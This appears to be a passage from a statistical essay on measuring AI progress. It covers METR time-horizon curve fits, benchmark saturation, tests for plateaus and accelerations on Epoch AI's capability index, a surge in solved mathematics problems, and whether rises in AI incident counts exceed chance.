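*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* uses a Bayesian model in which an AI model's chance of success depends on the gap between its ability and the task's difficulty. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs for the task, and it includes a random part because tasks of the same length can differ a lot. Ability follows one of four curves over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law or an S-curve with a ceiling.

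All four curves fit the data about equally well. Their scores for predicting left-out results differed by at most about six points on a log-probability scale, and their predicted probabilities were almost equally accurate. Their forecasts differed more. The table shows when each curve reaches 50% time horizons of one month and 125 years, with 95% intervals. One forecast of automated coding uses the 125-year level.

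| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

Each interval assumes its own curve is right, so none includes the largest uncertainty, which is the choice of curve. The intervals are also too narrow because the analysis treats human completion times as exact. The power law could bend upward or downward, and the data favoured an upward bend. But an S-curve fitted about as well, so the upward bend isn't good evidence against a slowdown. A fifth curve, which becomes infinite at a finite date, didn't help because the estimate of that date stayed where the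 starting assumptions had put it.

Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's original paper, replied that METR has data back to 2019. Kwa expected a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law to fit the whole period best. After the reanalysis added the older models, the predictive scores differed by only about three points, and no single smooth curve followed the early-2024 bend well.

A claim that METR overstates 80% time horizons about tenfold was also disputed in the replies. According to the original reanalysis, METR's figures describe a task of typical difficulty for its length. Kwa pointed out that METR fits its curve to all tasks, including unusually hard ones, and that description was withdrawn. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice METR's. He suspected that the reanalysis had mistaken noise in guessed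 completion times for differences in difficulty. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had a measured human completion time.

This disagreement about levels matters less for forecasts than the choice of curve. In the reanalysis, switching between the two definitions of an 80% horizon moves the 125-year date by about one to two years, while replacing the straight line with a quadratic moves the 50% date by two and a half years. Longer tasks may not settle the shape of the curve either. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may not keep rising steadily with human time beyond today's tasks. If difficulty levels off for a while, the time horizon will rise sharply even if the pace of research doesn't change.

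### How late the curves separate

An S-curve with ceiling L has the formula

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

The S-curve is steepest at its inflection point, t₀, where y has reached half the ceiling. Long before t₀, the exponential term is much larger than 1, so the formula is almost the same as the exponential Le^(r(t − t₀)). The percentage by which the S-curve falls below that exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached, so it is 1% lower at 1% of the ceiling and 10% lower at 10%.

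The invented example below starts from a time horizon of one hour. In the exponential case, the horizon doubles every four months. The S-curve begins at the same rate but has a ceiling of 1,000 hours. In the faster case, each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before.

| Months | S-curve | Exponential | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.9 hours | 8 hours | 9 hours |
| 24 | 60 hours | 64 hours | 124 hours |
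| 36 | 339 hours | 512 hours | 3,200 hours |
| 48 | 804 hours | 4,096 hours | 239,000 hours |

After two years, the highest of the three curves is about twice the lowest. METR's error bars have historically extended by about a factor of two in each direction, so a single model's score wouldn't be enough to tell the curves apart. After three years, the highest is almost ten times the lowest. A long series of measurements would distinguish the curves somewhat earlier, but only if the measurements remained comparable as the tasks got longer.

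The case for faster-than-exponential growth also depends on how success is defined. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, argued that growth in METR's time horizons might accelerate until they became infinite at a finite date. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* finds little support for this so far in METR's measure, but more when it compares AI models' success rates with people's on tasks of the same length. If people fail more often on long tasks, a fixed 50% target gets harder relative to human performance as tasks get longer. METR has given these human success rates little weight because the participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks.

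Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) make the opposite case in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted an S-curve to the 15 record-setting models in METR's data up to November 2025. Its inflection point was in June 2025, and its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison is biased strongly towards the S-curve, because METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while the S-curve was fitted by minimising errors in the horizon itself, which gives the latest models far more weight. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested every curve on the same data they had fitted it to.

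Later results ruled out this S-curve. Its inflection point was in June 2025, when the horizon was between 50 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that February) and nearly five hours (Claude Opus 4.5, that November). The ceiling is twice the level at the inflection point, so it had to be below ten hours. Opus 4.6, released four days before the preprint's date, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, though with a wide interval. By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take about a working week.

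Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting model, in which capability is the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. They proved that a product of evenly spaced S-curves keeps growing roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. In their fit, reasoning reaches its inflection point in June 2026, and the forecast diverges from METR's in July. The horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months in METR's November update, so the predicted slowdown looks too early. The general argument still holds, because a long exponential trend may consist of separate advances that each level off. If so, the trend will continue only as long as new advances arrive, and past scores are little help in predicting the next one.

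Growth can also slow without reaching a plateau. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly.

### Benchmarks that reach their ceiling

Scores on a single benchmark flatten near the ceiling even if ability keeps rising steadily, as in the earlier example where the yearly gain shrank from 38 points to 10.

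Small gains in ability are also harder to detect near the ceiling. If p is the score, a small increase in ability raises it in proportion to p(1−p), which is largest at 50%. At 95%, the same increase moves the score only 19% as far. Sampling error also shrinks, but by less, so measuring ability as precisely as at 50% takes about 5 times as many questions at 95% and 25 times as many at 99%. Errors in the answer key can also limit scores. If the key is wrong for 5% of questions, scores may never rise much above 95%.

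Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied how common this problem is. They reviewed 61 reports from major AI companies and many widely cited papers, and selected 60 text-based benchmarks. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its estimated standard error to get R. They then computed a saturation index, e^(−R²), which is near 1 when the top five models are too close to tell apart. The index was at least 0.7 for 29 benchmarks and at least 0.9 for 14.

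Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated (54.5% of those over five years old, compared with 42.9% of those under two), although the trend with age alone wasn't statistically significant. Private test sets didn't seem to help, but there were only four of them. Benchmarks with open-ended questions did no better than multiple-choice ones. Benchmarks written by experts resisted saturation better than others of similar age.

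The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues treated test size. To keep very large tests from dominating, they used the square root of the number of questions in the standard error, so a test with 1,000 questions counts as if it had about 32. If the top five models on that test score between 86% and 90%, the index is 0.79, which is "high". With all 1,000 questions counted, it would be 0.0005, or "very low". When they used the full number of questions for the whole sample, the ranking of benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% of benchmarks remained in the same category. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks saturate than about how many have.

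A high index also doesn't mean that progress has stopped. Five companies' models can be equally good while all of them improve quickly. Akhtar and colleagues use "saturation" only for benchmarks where the top models score close together and near the ceiling, and "stagnation" for those where they only score close together. But their index measures only how close the scores are to each other. Flaws in the test can also produce a high index. They cite OpenAI's finding that many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed had checks that rejected working solutions.

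Newer tests can still show progress after scores on older ones flatten. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, frontier models gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. It also helps to combine benchmarks of different difficulty, as Ho and colleagues did.

### How to show a plateau

If a test finds no significant growth, there may be no growth, or the data may be too noisy to show it. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) illustrates this uncertainty with six models that had scores on both MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. On a log-odds scale, the slope linking the two was 0.98, where 1 would mean that a given improvement looks equally large on both. The difference from 1 isn't significant, but the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 1.16. With six models, the comparison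 had 80% power only to detect differences of about 25% or more.

An equivalence test requires evidence that any effect is negligible. The analyst chooses the largest effect that would be too small to matter. The null hypothesis is that the real effect is at least that large, and the test supports equivalence only if the data rule this out. This means the whole 90% interval must lie between the chosen limits. For the two MMLU tests, the interval runs from about 0.84 to 1.12, so with limits of 0.9 and 1.1 the data show neither equivalence nor a difference.

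To claim a plateau, we need only an upper limit on the pace of growth. Suppose a plateau means that the ECI frontier rises by less than 3.5 points a year, a quarter of its recent pace. If the frontier follows a random walk with a monthly variance of v, its average yearly pace over T months has a standard error of 12√(v/T). The upper end of the 90% interval is the measured pace plus 1.645 standard errors. This is only a rough guide because the frontier is a record and can't fall, whereas a random walk can.

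In the summer of 2026, the frontier didn't move for 84 days after Claude Fable 5. With the two estimates of v from the variance-ratio calculation, 1.36 and 3.56, the upper limits on the growth rate are 14 and 22 points a year. The gap was therefore compatible with the old pace, and the record rose again in the autumn. While GPT-4 led the index, the frontier gained only 0.3 points in almost a year, but even then the upper limits would have been 7 and 11 points a year.

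With the smaller variance, the frontier would have to stay flat for about three and a half years to bring the limit below 3.5. Much less data would be enough if scores instead scattered independently around a fixed line. A plateau claim based on a few months of scores therefore depends on shocks being temporary. Even a successful test would describe only the period it covered, and GPT-4's run came just before the faster progress of 2024.

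### The slowdown claims of 2024 and 2025

The ECI record rose by 16.4 points in the year after November 2024, when several news reports said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were getting disappointing gains from larger training runs, and many people concluded that AI progress was stalling. The record went from 136.6 at the end of that month to 153.1 a year later, which is slightly faster than the average pace since.

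The reports were mainly about models without reasoning training, so it is fairer to look at those separately. In Epoch AI's data, the top score among them rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 137.6 with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, or about 11 points a year. It had risen only 3 points a year between GPT-4 and June 2024. The scores don't show how much computing power each gain took, so returns to larger training runs may still have been falling. But it was wrong to infer a general plateau from that, partly because companies had found another way to improve their models.

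The next wave of claims followed the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, which disappointed many people who had expected a leap like the one to GPT-4. GPT-5 scored 2.5 points above o3-pro, but o3-pro was two months old, and the expected gain over that time at 14 points a year is 2.3 points. GPT-5 scored 24 points above GPT-4. The line through the five earlier reasoning-model records predicted 150.5 for GPT-5's release date, half a point above its score.

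The sceptics' case looked stronger in October, when GPT-5 Pro raised the record by only 0.3 points and was about two points below Epoch AI's trend line, though still inside its 90% interval. By December, GPT-5.2 Pro was back on the line. The record rose by 12.5 points in the year after GPT-5's release, a little less than the usual 14, and then rose again in September. Some sceptics changed their minds. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, which had criticised straight-line forecasts, now carries the note "It looks like I was wrong!"

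These checks cover only what the ECI measures, and the ECI emphasizes coding and reasoning. Someone who found GPT-5 no more useful than its predecessors for everyday writing may have been right, even if the index was rising.

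## How much data a claim of acceleration needs

People usually announce a speed-up or a stall within months of the release that prompted the claim. Whether a few months of scores can support the claim depends on the size of the change, the amount of noise, and whether the noise is temporary or lasting. For each of the two trend models, we can calculate in advance how long we would have to wait for enough scores to test the claim.

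### The error in a difference between two slopes

Suppose we have T₁ years of data before a suspected break and T₂ years after it. We estimate a slope for each period and subtract one from the other. If the errors in the two slopes are independent, the variance of the difference is the sum of their variances.

In a deterministic trend, each score deviates independently from the line, with standard deviation s. The variance of a fitted slope is s² divided by the sum of the squared distances of the release dates from their average. For n models spread evenly over T years, that sum is about nT²/12, so

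standard error of the difference ≈ s√(12/(n₁T₁²) + 12/(n₂T₂²))

Four times as many models in each period would halve the error. A longer period helps more, because it adds models and spreads them over more time. If releases continue at the same rate, doubling the length of both periods divides the error by 2.8.

In a random walk with drift, the best estimate of the slope is the total gain divided by T. The shocks over T years add up to a variance of σ²T, where σ is the standard deviation of one year's accumulated shocks. Dividing the gain by T divides its variance by T², which leaves σ²/T for each period:

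standard error of the difference = σ√(1/T₁ + 1/T₂)

The number of models doesn't appear in this formula because the estimated drift depends only on the first and last scores, so only a longer period of data makes the estimate more precise. The unit of σ is points per root-year, because a random walk strays from its drift in proportion to the square root of time. With σ = 5, it typically strays 5 points in one year and 10 points in four years.

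### A doubling from 15 to 30 points a year

Epoch AI estimates that the ECI has risen about 15 points a year since April 2024. Suppose that rate doubles to 30, and that we have four years of earlier data and a σ of 5. Six months after the change, the standard error of the difference between the old and new rates is 5√(1/4 + 1/0.5), or 7.5 points a year. The expected difference of 15 is then two standard errors, just enough for significance at the two-sided 5% level.

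Six months of data gives only about 50% power, because the measured gap will be smaller than 15 about half the time. For 80% power, the expected gap has to be 2.8 standard errors, which takes about 13 months of data.

With temporary noise, the same change would be obvious much sooner. If 28 models came out in the earlier period and scores scatter around the line by 1.2 points, about as much as around the two lines in the Chow test, then five models in the six months after the break give a standard error of 3.0. The expected gap is almost five times that. Ten models would reduce the standard error to 2.4, but in the random walk it would still be 7.5.

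The table shows how many months of new data a random walk needs for 80% power, again with four years of earlier data.

| Change in yearly pace | σ = 3 | σ = 4 | σ = 5 | σ = 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 22.5, or 15 to 7.5 | 22 | 61 | 327 | never |
| 15 to 30, or 15 to 0 | 4 | 8 | 13 | 28 |
| 15 to 45 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

A complete stop is about as hard to detect as a doubling, because both change the pace by 15 points a year. The match is only approximate because a record can't fall. Halving the pace is as hard to detect as a 50% increase, since both change it by 7.5 points a year. At σ = 5, detecting either takes 27 years, because the earlier slope is uncertain too. Its standard error stays at 2.5 points a year however long we wait, so a change of 7.5 points a year is barely detectable.

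Assuming four years of steady earlier data is also generous. With two years at the old pace, which is closer to what the ECI offers, detecting a doubling of that pace with 80% power at σ = 5 takes 19 months.

### Estimating σ

The variance-ratio calculation already gives a rough estimate of σ. The 12 gaps between record-setters in Epoch AI's table gave a variance of 0.058 per day. Multiplying by 365 and taking the square root gives a σ of 4.6.

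The table gives a range because other methods of estimating σ give different values. Pairs of gaps give 3.0, the monthly series gives 6.5, and four-month changes in that series give 4.0. Even with a single method, the estimate of 4.6 from 12 gaps has a 95% interval of about 3.3 to 7.8. When σ is estimated from so few gaps, the cut-off for significance should also rise from 1.96 standard errors to about 2.2. In the example, a doubling then has an even chance of being significant at seven and a half months instead of six.

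If we estimate σ over short gaps, it includes some score error, which makes the waiting times too long. If σ covers only lasting shocks, we have to add the score error separately. An independent error of 1.5 points in each score raises the standard error after six months from 7.5 to 8.8. Testing each model more thoroughly would reduce that extra part, but not the part from lasting shocks.

### Simulated accelerations

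Ho and colleagues tested detection on artificial data, where they knew whether and when the pace had changed. In a typical setup, 600 models came out over ten years, and capability rose steadily until its pace changed at the start of 2027. Each model was scored on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. They then searched these scores for an acceleration using the same method as on the real ones.

With a baseline amount of noise, a doubling was detectable within two to three months if all models sped up. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. Noise had the largest effect, and detection took 4.1 times as long at four times the baseline noise as at half the baseline.

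That figure is close to what the formula for temporary noise implies. If releases come at a constant rate, the wait grows with the noise to the power of two-thirds, so eight times the noise means four times the wait. In a random walk, the wait grows roughly with the square of the noise, so eight times the noise would mean about 64 times the wait. The match may be partly luck, because the same formula implies that an eightfold acceleration should be detectable almost four times as fast as a doubling, but in the simulations the size of the acceleration hardly mattered.

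Two to three months is probably too optimistic for real data, because the simulated noise was temporary. In the random-walk example with σ = 5, an ordinary significance test would have only about a 27% chance of detecting a doubling after two and a half months.

The method's false positive rate was also high, averaging 38% in simulations without acceleration and ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Lasting shocks would probably raise it further, because a bent line fits a random walk well. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation and combining it with other evidence.

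### What an alarm means at a 38% false positive rate

Suppose the pace really doubles in 10% of the periods we monitor, and the method catches 90% of those doublings. (Both figures are assumptions.) Out of 1,000 periods, 100 contain a doubling, and the method flags 90 of them. It also flags 38% of the other 900, which is 342. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore

90 / (90 + 342) = 21%

An alarm roughly doubles the probability of an acceleration, from 10% to 21%, so about four alarms in five are false. An alarm would be real 42% of the time at the lowest simulated false positive rate (14%) and 16% of the time at the highest (54%). If a method had the same power but a 5% false positive rate, its alarms would be real 67% of the time.

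The absence of an alarm is more informative. Only 10 of the 568 periods without an alarm contain a doubling, so the probability of a doubling falls from 10% to under 2%. This depends on the 90% detection rate, which real data may not support. With one year of data and a σ of 5, the power to detect a doubling is about 76%, so the absence of an alarm would be weaker evidence against one.

The starting probability also matters. Someone who already thought a doubling was 30% likely, perhaps because a company had reported that AI was speeding up its research, would put it at 50% after the same alarm.

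### Testing after every release

Analysts of AI progress tend to repeat their tests whenever a new model comes out, and each repeat adds to the chance of a false positive. Peter Armitage and two colleagues calculated the effect in 1969 for 5% tests on accumulating data. The false positive rate is 8% with two equally spaced tests, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty. The rate grows more slowly than it would for independent tests, because each test includes all the earlier data. It still approaches 100% as tests are added, so someone who keeps testing for long enough will eventually find a significant change in a series whose pace never changed.

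One solution is to fix the number of looks at the data in advance and use a stricter cut-off. With five looks, requiring 2.41 standard errors each time instead of 1.96 keeps the total false positive rate at 5%. Another method requires 4.56 standard errors at the first of five looks and only 2.04 at the last, so only a very large change triggers an alarm early on.

Monitoring of AI progress has no planned last look, which makes a CUSUM chart (short for cumulative sum) more suitable. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for quality control in factories. To watch for a doubling from 15 to 30 points a year, we compare each month's gain x(t) with 1.875 points, halfway between the two monthly rates, and keep a running total:

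S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − 1.875)

The total tends to fall back to zero at the old pace and to rise by about 0.6 points a month at the new one. The alarm level determines how often false alarms occur. With σ = 5, a level of 4.8 points gives, on average, one false alarm about every ten years and detects a doubling after about eight months. At the same false alarm rate, the average delay is about four months with σ = 3 and eleven months with σ = 6.5.

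The CUSUM chart, applied to the monthly ECI frontier from June 2024, raises an alarm in December 2024, when o1 came out three months after o1-mini. The jump was real, but the frontier then rose about 14 points a year, so the alarm was wrong as a sign that the pace had doubled to 30. A CUSUM can't distinguish a large jump from a steeper slope. If we restart the total at zero after the alarm, it never exceeds 1.8 through June 2026.

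The autumn of 2026 didn't trigger an alarm either. GPT-6 Astra raised the record by about 3.5 points in September, which took the total to 1.6, and a month without a new record brought it back to zero. Claude Fable 5.2 beat Astra by 5 points in November, which took the total to 3.1. Astra's original score, from before the index was revised, would have set off a false alarm.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test suits a change with a known start date. After each month, we recalculate how much more likely the data are under the new pace than under the old one. For a 5% false positive rate and 80% power, we would accept the doubling when this ratio reaches 16 and reject it when the ratio falls to 0.21. If we start counting on 1 September 2026, the ratio at the end of November is 5.7, which favours a doubling but is too low to accept it. If we start on 1 July, the ratio is 0.6, which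 slightly favours the old pace, because the count now includes two months without a record. The test is valid only if we choose the start date before seeing the autumn scores.

Tests of a single model need rules of this kind too. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a trigger based on how often a model completes a simulated network intrusion, with the number of trials fixed in advance. The trigger fires when the lower end of the confidence interval is above zero, which is meant to keep a decision from depending on one lucky run. But with the proposed kind of interval, a single success always puts the lower end above zero. A model with a true success rate of 1% would have about a 10% chance of setting off the trigger in ten trials and about a 63% chance in a hundred.

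### Testing many metrics

Testing several metrics raises the chance of a false positive, just as testing one metric several times does. Epoch AI's April 2026 study used four capability metrics. If four metrics were independent and none had changed, at least one would pass a 5% test 19% of the time. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the cut-off by the number of tests, so each metric needs a p-value of 0.0125 or lower. This works however strongly the metrics are correlated, but it is stricter than necessary when they mostly move together, as the ECI and the time horizon do.

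In the example with σ = 5, the correction increases the time needed to detect a doubling with 80% power from 13 months to almost 22. An analyst who names one main metric in advance avoids this delay and can treat the others as supporting evidence. For dozens of benchmarks, controlling the share of reported changes that are false may make more sense. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does this by ranking the p-values from smallest to largest and comparing each with a cut-off that rises with its rank.

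Searching many dates for a break requires its own statistical correction. *TasteVal* (2026) estimates a "compute multiplier" from tests of AI models' judgement about experiments, and looks for a break at every release date with at least three models on each side. The strongest break is at 11 December 2025, when GPT-5.2 came out, with an F-statistic of 26.5. To correct for the search, *TasteVal* repeated it on 3,000 artificial series without a break, and fewer than one in a thousand had an F-statistic that high.

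A p-value below 0.001 would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for up to 50 metrics, so choosing among a few metrics can't explain the result, but lasting shocks might. The artificial series came from resampling the deviations around a single line, which breaks up any long runs above or below it. The real deviations are positive at both ends of the period and negative in the middle, which fits either an acceleration or a random walk. Resampling the gains between models would be a stricter test of the break.

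### When a few months are enough

A little data is enough to show a very large change. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open mathematics problems by how often papers mention them. By early December 2026, AI systems and mathematicians had resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, compared with an earlier record of four in a year.

Even if that record were the normal pace, we would expect two solutions in six months. If solutions arrived independently at that pace, the probability of 32 or more would be about 2 × 10⁻²⁷. The 95% interval for the underlying six-month rate is 22 to 45, so its lower end is 11 times the record pace.

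The solutions weren't really independent, since one new model can solve many problems at once. OpenAI published results on 372 problems in a single day. But suppose the 32 solutions came in just four independent batches of eight. At the old record pace, we would expect a quarter of a batch in six months, and four or more would still happen only about once in 7,500 such periods. (Incident counts have similar clusters but usually much smaller changes, so they need more data.)

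The intrusion test in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* is a smaller example. Three models released between November 2025 and February 2026 failed all 35 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview then succeeded in 6 of 10. If all 45 attempts had the same chance of success, the probability that all six successes would fall among Mythos Preview's ten attempts would be about 3 in 100,000. GPT-5.5's 2 successes in 10 are much less conclusive, because the same calculation gives a probability of about 1 in 22.

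The number of solved problems can surge even if capability keeps growing at its usual pace. In the earlier example of an S-shaped benchmark curve, 14 index points multiplied the odds of success by about seven. If many famous problems were just out of reach, another year at that pace could be enough to solve many of them, especially if companies also made far more attempts. The count is therefore overwhelming evidence that people and AI systems are solving problems faster, but much weaker evidence about the slope of the ECI.

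Selection can still affect the size of the increase. Solving a problem makes papers mention it more often, so a ranking that counts those later mentions would favour solved problems. A list compiled today may also leave out problems that mathematicians solved decades ago and now know as theorems, which would make the old pace look too slow. Selection would have to inflate the ratio between the two rates at least elevenfold to explain the whole increase.

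Changes in who does the work and who keeps the records also matter. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) quotes djbinder's figures for the top 300 problems, which show that 95 were resolved in 2026 and that people working without AI solved only seven of those. Better record-keeping probably doesn't explain most of the surge, since it should have raised the human count as well. It did distort an earlier series. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a list of questions posed by Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but some of the solutions were years old and the list had only just been updated.

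A count of results also depends on the number of attempts, which the count itself doesn't show. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that OpenAI's 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, a rate of 9%, while an earlier announcement had a rate of 45%. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse, because the two sets of problems were different. The definition of a result matters too, since 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% covered special cases.

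A fixed list of problems avoids some of these difficulties, but the date of the list matters. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI systems the same 68 problems with a budget of $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra solved 3%. All 68 were still open in August 2026, so the list left out everything AI had already solved, and Bloom had picked them partly for their difficulty. Koucký and Rozhoň, in *TCS500 benchmark*, instead list problems in theoretical computer science that were open on 1 January 2026, keep those solved since, and record the earliest public date they can find for each solution. Applying that design to several starting years would give a much fairer comparison of the old and new pace.

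## When a rise in incident counts exceeds chance

Harmful events happen at irregular intervals, so an incident count changes from year to year even if the underlying rate stays the same. How much it can change by chance depends on the number of incidents and on whether they happen independently.

### The main public series

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public list that opened in 2020. Human editors review submissions and accept alleged cases in which an AI system played a part in harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. Stanford HAI's annual AI Index uses the database and reports 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. The security firm RockCyber quotes an earlier edition that put the 2024 total 56.4% above the 2023 total, so the 2023 figure was 149. The software company Surfshark found 91 incidents for 2022 in data it downloaded in June 2023.

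These totals change over time because the editors keep adding older events. By July 2025, the database had 265 incidents for 2024, according to The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025). That is 14% more than the AI Index figure. The news site TechRound reports 346 incidents for 2025 instead of 362.

The other main series is the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Software groups news articles about the same event, and language models then sort the events (OECD, *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*). An incident has led to harm, while a hazard could plausibly do so. One listed hazard was a bank chief executive's warning about job cuts. The OECD's *AIM* page showed about 17,048 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026, up from about 16,379 in mid-July, an increase of roughly ten a day. Stanford HAI gives a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026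 and a six-month average of 326.

The OECD began using language models to classify entries in November 2024 and has been reclassifying older entries the same way. Until it finishes, a difference between counts from before and after that date may reflect the change of method.

### Incidents and reports

A report is an article or other document about an incident, so one incident can have many reports. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues describe more than 750 incidents supported by over 3,000 reports, or about four reports each. McGregor (2026) notes in *Funding the AIID* that the database had passed 5,000 reports by January 2026. A headline about "5,000 AI incidents" would therefore overstate the number of incidents several times over.

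Deciding where one incident ends and the next begins takes judgement. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could list the scandal as one incident or list each family's case separately. The OECD's software adds articles to an event for four days, so later coverage is likely to become a new entry. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that this splits single incidents into several, whereas the AIID sometimes groups closely related events under one title.

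### The Poisson test for two counts

The simplest model of a count assumes that incidents happen independently and at a constant average rate. If we expect λ incidents in a year, the probability of exactly k is

P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

If yearly incident counts follow a Poisson distribution, their variance equals their mean. With 100 expected incidents, the standard deviation is 10, so most years will have between 80 and 120.

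To compare two years, we divide the difference between the counts by its standard error. The variances add, and each count is an estimate of its own variance:

z = (n₂ − n₁) / √(n₁ + n₂)

If a database has 100 incidents one year and 120 the next, z is 20/√220, or about 1.35. A gap at least that large in either direction occurs about 18% of the time when the underlying rate hasn't changed, so chance could easily produce this rise. A rise from 1,000 to 1,200 is also 20%, but its z is about 4.3, which chance would almost never produce.

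An exact version of the test works better for small counts. If the rate is the same in two equally long periods, each incident is equally likely to fall in either, like a coin toss. Going from one incident to three is like getting three heads in four tosses, which is unremarkable. After a year with three incidents, the next year would need at least 12 for the rise to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test.

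### Overdispersion

Incidents often come in batches, as when a fraud ring targets several countries or a faulty update affects thousands of cars. Suppose that nine batches in ten contain a single incident and the tenth contains six. The variance of the yearly count is then three times its mean. To correct for this excess variation, called overdispersion, we divide z by the square root of three. For the rise from 100 to 120, z falls from 1.35 to about 0.8, and a gap that large would occur by chance more than 40% of the time.

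Counting reports instead of incidents has the same effect. If every incident had four reports, the rise from 100 to 120 incidents would become a rise from 400 to 480 reports. The Poisson formula would then give a z of 2.7, which looks significant, although the extra reports contain no new evidence of a higher rate. The variance of the report count is four times its mean, and correcting for that brings z back to 1.35.

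The negative binomial model is the standard way to allow for overdispersion. It assumes that the underlying rate itself varies, which gives

variance = μ + αμ²

Here μ is the expected count and α measures how much the rate varies. With μ = 100 and α = 0.02, the variance is 300, again three times the mean. But in this model the ratio of variance to mean grows with the expected count, reaching nine at μ = 400, so collecting more incidents helps less than under the Poisson model. Even with an unlimited number of incidents, each year's count would have a standard deviation of 14% of its mean, and a 20% difference between two years could never be strong evidence of a lasting change.

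Overdispersion depends partly on how a database dates its entries. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) fitted Poisson and negative binomial models to monthly counts of incidents with autonomous vehicles. When incidents were counted by event date, the mean was 0.62 a month and the variance 0.75, only 1.2 times as large, and the negative binomial model fitted hardly better than the Poisson. Overdispersion was greater when incidents were counted by report date. Counts by report date also fell over time, while counts by event date rose by an estimated 12% or so a year (95% interval 3% to 22%).

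### How many incidents a test needs

Suppose we want 80% power to detect a rise by a fraction r between two equal periods, at the two-sided 5% level. The expected z must be 2.8, the same as for a change in slope. Setting the expected difference to 2.8 standard errors and solving for the first period's count gives

n₁ = 7.85 φ (2 + r) / r²

where φ is the ratio of variance to mean.

| Rise | Incidents needed in the first period, φ = 1 | φ = 3 |
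|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,650 | 4,950 |
| 20% | 430 | 1,300 |
| 50% | 80 | 240 |
| 100% | 24 | 71 |

Halving the size of the rise roughly quadruples the number of incidents needed to detect it. The AIID's 362 incidents in 2025 are slightly too few to reliably detect a 20% rise. If the underlying rate goes up by that much in 2026, the test has a 73% chance of detecting it if incidents are independent, but only about 32% if the variance of the counts is three times their mean (φ = 3).

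### Which published rises pass

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis as being in its early stages. The AI Index gives its totals without margins of error, but readers can calculate them with the formulas above. The last row of the table covers a small category, incidents that a language model rated as having a high impact on national security. It comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses the model to sort AIID entries.

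| Series | Counts | z, φ = 1 | z, φ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID, 2022 to 2023 | 91 to 149 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| AIID, 2023 to 2024 | 149 to 233 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| AIID, 2024 to 2025 | 233 to 362 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| High national-security impact, 2023 to 2024 | 10 to 29 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

All three rises in the annual total pass the test, even if the variance is three times the mean (φ = 3). Chance would be a plausible explanation for the latest rise only if φ exceeded seven. The Poisson interval for the 2025 increase runs from 32% to 83%. This increase also passes under most revisions of the data. Using the later figure of 265 for 2024 lowers z to 3.9, or 2.2 with φ = 3. Only pairing 265 with the lower 2025 count of 346 makes z fall just short, at 1.9 with φ = 3, and that comparison is uneven because editors had had less time to add incidents from 2025.

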